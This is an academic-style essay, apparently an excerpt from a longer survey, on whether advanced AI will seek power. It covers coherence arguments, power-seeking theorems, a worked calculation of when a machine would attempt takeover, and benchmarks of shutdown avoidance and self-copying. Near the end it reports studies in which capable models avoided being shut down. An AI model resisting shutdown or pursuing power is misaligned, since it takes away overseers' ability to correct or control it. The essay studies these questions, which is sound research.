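Omohundro's 2008 argument for such goals starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose an agent owns a landscape painting. It prefers a portrait to the landscape, a still life to the portrait, and the landscape to the still life, and it will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A dealer gives it the portrait for the landscape and $1, then the still life for the portrait and $1, then the landscape for the still life and $1. The agent has its landscape back but has lost $3, and after 100 such rounds it has lost $300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

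Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite its own program would notice such losses and remove their cause. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The owner of the landscape violates this condition.
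- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is too large.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Omohundro derived the drives by asking what would make such an agent score poorly on its own utility function. He included the familiar threats of being altered, switched off or short of resources, but also the possibility that the agent would measure its own success wrongly.

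In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. The function could assign 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, which is the redescription Grietzer accepts. A robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers maximises such a function perfectly, and nobody would expect it to protect itself or gather resources. In a comment under the post, Shah suggested imagining an AI that can predict everything with certainty. It never has to weigh probabilities, so the theorem requires little more than that its preferences don't go in circles. It would be very surprising if that alone made the AI a threat.

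Even behavior that looks like being money-pumped can be interpreted as coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris. Similarly, the owner of the landscape may like a change of picture.

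Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses the point. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what it really prefers, which an observer may not be able to see. Imagine an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. These choices could be coherent if the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants a good membership and a low bill, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

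The people who build or use the assistant have a similar reason to fix it, and a rival that wastes less may replace it. Grace expects such repairs to leave a system wanting roughly what it wanted before. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Because its choices no longer conflict, it will get more of what it wants.

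This seems right about systems that already want things like money or gym memberships. It gives less reason to expect goals in a system that has none, and Grace concedes that the arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* raises the possibility that an agent with a fixed utility function is only one of several stable forms a growing mind could take, though its author admits not knowing whether this is true.

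### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

According to Thorstad, many who argue that agents will pursue power assume, without arguing for it, that the agents have goals and optimise them. He cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who has examined the coherence argument premise by premise and thinks it fails.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a chance of one in a trillion. That is odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose by it, since the disaster might have happened. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also rejects the money-pump argument for completeness. Suppose an agent can't compare a career in law with one in music. It might swap a law job for a music job, then swap that for a slightly worse law job. It can avoid this loss without learning to compare the two careers, by refusing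 anything worse than an option it has already given up.

Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps helps an agent much. A pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. People who take advantage of others mostly use lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Companies whose boards vote by majority survive fierce competition, even though such a board can have circular preferences when every member is consistent. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

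Full consistency also takes a lot of computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because an agent would have to compare an exponentially growing number of possible futures. Bales concludes that optimisation will push advanced AI *towards* maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it often meets and that carry a real danger of exploitation. We would still need to know roughly what its utility function is to predict what it will do.

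### Whether language models have coherent preferences

If this pressure exists, one might expect more capable models to have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, with the two in either order. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

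chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a number into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. If x's average utility is 1 point above y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random between each pair. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. In 20 small scenarios, they valued an intermediate situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named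 the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Later work makes these preferences look more fragile. Asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers can hide an inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice, but treats their ability to ignore irrelevant features of the question as a separate matter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) stresses how much a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it, and describes earlier studies in which questionnaire answers changed with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions.

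Another difficulty is that models' numerical judgements can be inconsistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. Their study concerns what models say about *people's* preferences, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that a model can produce a sensible ranking more easily than a consistent set of prices.

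The more important question is whether the preferences affect what the models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the coherent rankings in seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three other models saw the task and the two entries, but not the outcomes, and judged which entry was better.

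| What the prompts differed in | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since they did when asked to try hard, but the prospect of an outcome they said they preferred didn't improve their work.

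Models did noticeably worse work when winning would fund something harmful. This counts against the suggestions that they recognized that the sponsor was imaginary, or that a conscientious writer does equally good work for any cause. But the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the poor work may be a learned response to certain topics. On this evidence, a coherent ranking describes how a model answers a certain kind of question, and one can't assume that the model will plan to bring about what it ranks highest.

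### Rewarding success on long tasks

In another reply to Shah, Yudkowsky grants that a system could have preferences about its exact history but expects training to remove them. When developers grade a system by outcomes, a strategy of running in circles gets a low grade. The coherence argument then depends on developers mostly rewarding outcomes during training.

Reinforcement learning often makes systems more goal-directed. Suppose a programming agent has to fix a fault in a large piece of software, and gets a reward only if the program passes its tests 200 actions later. Training will strengthen habits that help it reach that result, such as noticing obstacles, trying other approaches and checking its own work. The General Problem Solver used much the same loop, but its programmers wrote it in explicitly, whereas the agent learns it through training.

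A system that has learned these habits will pursue a goal for as long as the task lasts. What it pursues afterwards depends on how the training generalises. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Wanting keys and wanting to open chests would have led to much the same behaviour in training, so the difference showed only in the new environment. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from simple game-playing agents about models trained on most of human knowledge, which can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a model that can explain the mistake may still make it, so this ability doesn't settle the matter.

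Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness in language models directly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and others gave models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights they had to measure. They tested the necessary skills separately, then compared each model's performance with how well it would do if it used those skills fully. Most models fell short, often measuring less carefully or working less hard than they could have, and encouragement changed the results only moderately. Goal-directedness in this sense differs from ability, and newer models with more training on long tasks may well score higher.

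A different line of research looks at how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should make the same mistake every time, while a confused system should make a different one each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias, because its outputs average 10, but its variance is 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

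Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were less consistent but about equally accurate. In one family of models, the larger versions' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team expects advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

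Critics doubt that the measure supports this forecast. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. This model is hardly ever wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure groups together kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

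The link between long reasoning and inconsistency is also hard to interpret. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments allow other conclusions. Even across answers to the same question, a model may reason for longer because it is unsure, in which case the longer reasoning doesn't cause the inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues concede that, as models improve, random error and failure to learn the training objective should both shrink towards zero. If the developers chose a bad objective, that mistake will then account for most of the remaining error, which is close to what Bostrom feared. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, so they give little evidence about that case.

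A system also doesn't have to be very coherent to be dangerous. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that a nematode worm may well be more coherent than a person, since most of what it does serves a few simple purposes. People are still much more dangerous to orcas than nematodes are.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

Some demanding work may not need a lasting goal. Suppose a company gives a model 4,000 unsolved mathematics problems, one prompt each, and the model makes progress on 360 (9%).

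Solving a research problem takes a great deal of means-end reasoning. To prove a theorem, a mathematician may need a lemma, and to prove the lemma she may need a better way of describing the objects. An AI model would have to do something similar, dropping approaches that failed and keeping those that helped. But people would supply the goal in each prompt, and the work would end once the model had a proof. The model would not need to care about mathematics between problems, or to seek more computers for the next one. Success would be strong evidence that a system can reach the frontier of a difficult subject without a lasting goal of its own.

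It would be weaker evidence that such a system has no lasting goals, because its proofs would look much the same either way. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well, because a problem can fit in one prompt, the facts don't change while the model works, and a proof needs no money or cooperation. Bringing a new drug to market takes years of running trials, raising funds and responding to regulators. A single prompt could start that project, but whatever carried it out would have to pursue the same goal throughout.

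### The demand for agents

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built an argument on projects of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he avoids the word "intelligence" and describes systems with three properties.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and business strategy.
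- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

In Thorstad's account of the argument, the first two premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of 65%, and the second a probability of 80% if the first is true, so the probability that both are true is 52%. His remaining premises concern what misaligned systems would do and how much damage would follow.

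He gives three reasons to expect systems that plan. Many useful jobs involve pursuing an objective in a changing world. It may also be easier to train one system that plans than to build a separate tool for each step. And planning may appear as a by-product when developers want only some other sophisticated ability.

Drexler thinks AI could become superhuman as a growing collection of services, without containing any agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, discuss this view alongside the worry that people won't be able to resist building agents. An AI can help someone more if it takes on more of her job, and a company that insists on approving every step may lose customers to one that doesn't. The market so far supports the worry, since companies now sell agents that write, run and correct software with little supervision.

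Carlsmith's argument does not need a definition of intelligence, because it derives means-end reasoning from a forecast about what people will build rather than from the meaning of a word, as Bostrom did. Müller and Cannon could call his systems unintelligent, and Chollet could say that they had merely acquired a lot of skills, without affecting the forecast. But the argument now depends on facts about technology and business, which could turn out differently. Developers might find that people trust systems like Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI more than agents, or governments might forbid some kinds of agent.

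The forecast also covers very different kinds of agents. Someone who asks a program to book a holiday wants it to plan for ten minutes and then stop. The program has an objective and makes plans, but controlling a data centre would rarely improve them. An agent that manages a pension fund, defends a computer network or runs a company has a job with no natural end. It has to keep working for years against competitors, and more money, information and influence would help it almost every day. Demand for such agents is the best reason to expect machines with lasting goals, because developers would build those goals in at customers' request rather than create them by accident.

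## Whether choosing effective means leads to seeking power

An agent that runs a company for years will often find money and influence useful, and a good planner will notice this. It still may not try to take power from people, because getting useful things can mean giving up too much, and most agents want more than one thing.

Thorstad therefore adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help to achieve a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power). The third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many of these agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The case for existential risk depends on this claim, which the two weaker ones don't establish. Money, for example, helps people achieve many of their goals, and most people pursue it by working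 for a salary. Very few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because people also care about others, fairness and the law, and even fewer want to rule the world.

An agent would go that far only if it cared very little about disempowering people, or if enough of something else it valued would outweigh the harm. Suppose the pi machine counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million points and each extra digit as a gain of one. It would then disempower humanity whenever it expected to gain more than a million extra digits by doing so. A system with a lesser flaw in its values, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, is also misaligned but need not be dangerous.

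Russell imagines a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and explained that the point of curing cancer is to prevent suffering. But a model that can explain why a plan is wrong may still carry it out, especially if training has rewarded it only for fast cures.

### Counting goals

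*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to derive power-seeking mathematically. It represents a highly intelligent agent as one with an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. It then examines which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

In a simple example of the argument, a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If all rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely, each outcome has a 1/4 chance of coming first. The machine therefore has reason to switch off with probability 1/4 and to stay on with probability 3/4.

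The theorem doesn't assume that all rankings are equally likely. If a reward function gives its highest reward to being off, swapping that reward with the reward for A, B or C gives the machine a reason to stay on and choose that option instead. So for every reward function that favours switching off, three rearranged versions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for more complicated environments. Roughly, if one action makes available everything that another does and more, apart from differences in labelling, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The same holds when an observer is unsure of the agent's reward function and rearranges the probabilities assigned to different reward functions.

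They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

power in state s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. In the toy case, suppose each outcome lasts forever and has a random reward between 0 and 1. The machine's power is then 1/2 if it switches off, the average of one random number, and 3/4 if it stays on, the average of the highest of three. The tendency to keep options open also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, it considers only the next step, so later options make no difference to it.

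Now suppose that developers train machines to switch off when they finish a job, and that 90% of the trained machines rank being off first. Only 10% then have reason to stay on. This is consistent with the theorem. Rearranging the outcomes produces three imaginary groups of machines: one where 90% rank A first, one where 90% rank B first, and one where 90% rank C first. All three groups favour staying on, but the developers didn't build any of them.

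Thorstad makes this objection with an example about a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person gives the two outcomes would make her a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to her options, most rearrangements of her values favour some crime. But adding bad options doesn't make her good values a matter of luck, and she is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

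The best reply is to count only the goals that training leaves open. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar did this in 2023 and, according to *The Veto Variable*, argued that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training might determine how a machine ranks the outcomes it has met but not how it ranks unfamiliar ones. If the remaining possibilities are about equally likely, the figure for a new situation goes back up to 3/4. If machines carry over what they have learned, it could stay near 10%. Counting goals can't determine which figure is right, because that depends on how trained systems generalise.

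Real systems are also far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument can apply to them anyway. A system only needs to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. In one of their examples, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and eat a cherry or an apple. A rule could take a number from 1 to 6 and send him left only if the number is 1. This rule optimises nothing, but five of its six settings keep him alive. A rule that always sent him left would not be retargetable.

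Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks. This seems plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt that such systems will seek power, because people who can easily redirect a system can direct it to switch off when asked. The theorem counts all possible settings equally, but developers choose a setting for a reason.

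The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the toy case, a machine with random preferences will enter it 10 times out of 13. Engineers could then make machines safe by adding pointless states. A defender can say that an intelligent machine would see that the ten states are similar and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but it means we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

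Even if most machines would avoid shutdown, they might not try to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales could seek it.

### What random desires favour

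Gallow grants defenders the assumption that Thorstad disputes. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that always chooses rationally but has random desires, so we have no reason to expect it to prefer one possible world to another, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

If the agent faces a single choice between two actions, we can't predict which it will choose, because its desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are. With three or more actions, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to world 1 and another to world 2, while a third leads to world 3 or world 4 on the toss of a coin. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of two worlds, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the value of a single world. If the value of each world follows the same bell curve, the agent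 will choose each of the certain actions about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30% of the time. This bias is small and has no obvious connection with power. It may even count against cognitive enhancement, because an agent that improves its own mind may find it harder to predict what it will do next.

When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize on each of four days, and the game ends when it takes one. It will wait on the first day unless it likes that day's prize best, so it waits 3/4 of the time, as in the toy case.

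This bias can make an agent more likely to risk its own survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources in general. A billion dollars would help many people achieve their ends, but few of them try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

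A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of its models includes actions that improve the agent's later position. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers, which the agent can nudge. The agent can also spend its early steps gathering resources, inventing technology or improving its own predictions, all of which let it change the numbers more effectively later. The reader expected most random goals to favour doing this first. Gallow answered that the proofs cover every decision problem, including this one, and that two biases would work against each other in it. More of the possible plans start by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger.

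The reader seems to be right about first moves. Suppose there are 1,000 complete plans that all leave the same amount to chance, so each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and 900 of them start with buying computers. Gallow proved that the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other between any two of these plans, but it will still buy computers first 90% of the time. If those 900 plans left more to chance than the rest, the agent's bias against leaving things to chance would have to be strong to outweigh their greater number, and better predictions would weaken that bias in the reader's model. But the model also assumes that power is easy to get and that nobody resists. Gallow concludes, roughly, that whether advanced AI will face such conditions depends on facts about the world.

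### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to take an action if the action promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

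Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Sporadic publishing, for instance, helps an academic get tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, as the obvious definition has it, we need to know what to compare the action with, and doing nothing won't work as the standard. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and will get it only if he does nothing more about it. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Other fixed standards have similar problems.

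Once we name the alternative, Sharadin argues, Bostrom's premise is either harmless or false.

| Comparison | True for almost any goal? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring extreme resources rather than none | Plausibly | Only if the agent has no third option |
| Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones | No | Yes |

Eating people would serve almost any goal of a man called Brett better than eating poison would, but this is no reason to fear him, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Similarly, an agent that could easily get moderate resources would never have to choose between extreme resources and none, and Sharadin suggests that a basic income for machines could ensure this. Many goals don't need more than moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone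 who wants to be middle-class would fail by becoming too rich.

Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. On this view, getting a bigger computer doesn't promote counting grains of sand, because it doesn't increase the number counted. But buying seeds wouldn't promote growing tomatoes either, so the view has to give probability some role, as its supporters usually do.

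A defender of Bostrom can answer that an agent which maximises expected utility already compares all its options. The pi machine can choose moderate resources, but it will choose extreme ones if it expects them to yield more digits. Sharadin responds that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended like the pi machine's, and that having resources is different from pursuing them, because pursuing extreme resources is harder and can fail badly.

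The second response is correct, but how much it helps depends on the odds of success. Suppose a modest plan is certain to yield 100 units of what an agent wants, while an attempt to seize far more resources would yield 10,000 units if it worked and nothing if it failed. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth 500 units on average, so the agent makes it, but with a 0.5% chance it is worth only 50, so the agent keeps to the modest plan. An agent that is much better than people at planning may have better odds than they do.

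The first response matters less if people deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as managing a pension fund. Those agents would be no safer even if most *possible* goals were as modest as buying gum. But anyone who argues this way gives up Bostrom's claim to have shown something about superintelligent agents without assuming much about what they want, which is the claim Sharadin targets.

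### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens in the world. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and leave the world much as it would have been without the agent, but it can also do other things. This account gives defenders of the idea a better answer to Dreamland, because adding sheep-counting states to shutdown doesn't expand what the agent can do to the world.

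Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has random goals, so it is equally likely to favour any outcome. Suppose it can take a key to rooms 1 and 2 or a key to rooms 1, 2 and 3, and wants only to enter its favourite room. There is a 1/3 chance that its favourite is room 3, in which case it needs the key to all three rooms. Otherwise either key will do, and it picks one at random. The probability that it takes the key to all three rooms is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Tarsney proves that such an agent is always more likely to choose the larger of two sets of possibilities when the larger set includes everything in the smaller one.

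Some kinds of power are useful for every goal. Suppose that a small budget lets an agent give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others, while a large budget lets it give any one of them an 80% chance, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes will want the large budget. Gallow objects to results like this that an ability is trivially useful if the agent gives up nothing to get it, and that the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the agent would also give something up to get the large budget. For example, an agent that values its favourite outcome at 1 and everything else at 0 expects 0.5 from the small budget and 0.8 from the large one. To get the large budget, it would accept any risk below 37.5% of ending up with nothing.

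Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. One lets it rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest equally likely. An "easy to please" agent values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while a "hard to please" agent values one at 1 and the others at 0.

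| Expected value | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

This problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in Tarsney's framework can expect to do better than that, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence could predict a lot about machines with a good chance of getting such power, but much less about machines in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't come close to it.

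Defenders can say that Bostrom was worried about just this kind of machine, and that the prospect of near-absolute power might guide a machine's decisions long before it was close to getting that power. Suppose a machine expects a value of 0.3 from cooperating with people, 0.95 from near-absolute power and 0 from a failed attempt to get it. It will make the attempt if the chance of success is above about 32% (0.3 ÷ 0.95). If cooperating is worth 0.9, the chance has to be above about 95%. So people could discourage such a machine by making cooperation more rewarding or takeover less likely to succeed. Neither would work for long if machines became so capable that takeover was almost certain to succeed.

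Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and those goals may turn out to be good. One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But agents that want different things and won't defer to one another can't all have such power. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

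An agent may also care how it gets what it wants. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved, from six assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only because of the effects. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares an agent that also cares about the interference itself with a dog that picks up something revolting on a walk and prefers to eat it unless its owner asks it to drop it. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop, and still be very good at finding means to its ends. Whether developers can reliably train such a preference into a powerful system is a separate question.

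### Evidence from language models

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for testing whether language models reason in the ways the convergence argument predicts. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and other deception. They asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained in other ways. If reinforcement learning makes systems more goal-directed, one might expect it to raise their scores.

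Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in many other ways. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing one model at 16 points in its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers have released versions from each stage. It first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o then scored the model's response to each of the 76 tasks from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour being tested. Scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

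| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning to prefer better answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning started, peaked early in that stage and then fell to less than half of its original level. Each task accounts for about 1.3 percentage points, so small changes between neighbouring versions mean little. The overall fall is more convincing, because GPT-4o flagged 13 tasks after the first stage that it no longer flagged at the end, and only 3 changed the other way. The rate for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two points, though the researchers didn't test the versions in between.

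The figures depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.8% of responses on average, and on only 55.3% at the peak. If both judges had flagged 46% of the responses at the peak at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. They agreed on 88.2% of the final model's responses, but two judges who each flagged 12% at random would agree on 79%, because both would leave most responses unflagged. Human ratings of a sample of responses would help show which judge to trust.

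The wording of the tasks matters too. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. It is asked for its plans, including any steps that people might not notice right away. A model that suggests something underhand may just be giving the user what they seem to want. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone. They found that tone and two other features of the wording explained about 15% of the variation in scores. A statistical correction for harmful tone left the fall unchanged, but it could miss more complicated effects of wording. They also limited response length, which may have cut off a model that reasons at length before it reaches a plan.

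A judge that flags a response has found instrumental reasoning in the text. A stable disposition would have to show up across different wordings and settings, and affect what the model does when it can act. Alparslan and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model writes from the goals it has. A model that stops writing about how to appear aligned, they point out, may have stopped reasoning that way or may only have become less likely to express it. Conversely, a model that writes a plan for gaining power may only be playing a role.

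The study is therefore good evidence against a simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental reasoning. It gives less evidence about the agents that companies most want to build. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward however many computers or allies a system has, so training on such problems does little to reward acquiring either, whereas training an agent to run a business for months could reward acquiring both.

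Tests in which a model can act come closer to measuring a disposition. Thorstad discusses a study in which models learned partway through a task that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models usually avoided the shutdown. A clear instruction to allow it almost eliminated this avoidance in two of them but not in the third. Another team found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the researchers explained either how to comply or why they wanted the shutdown.

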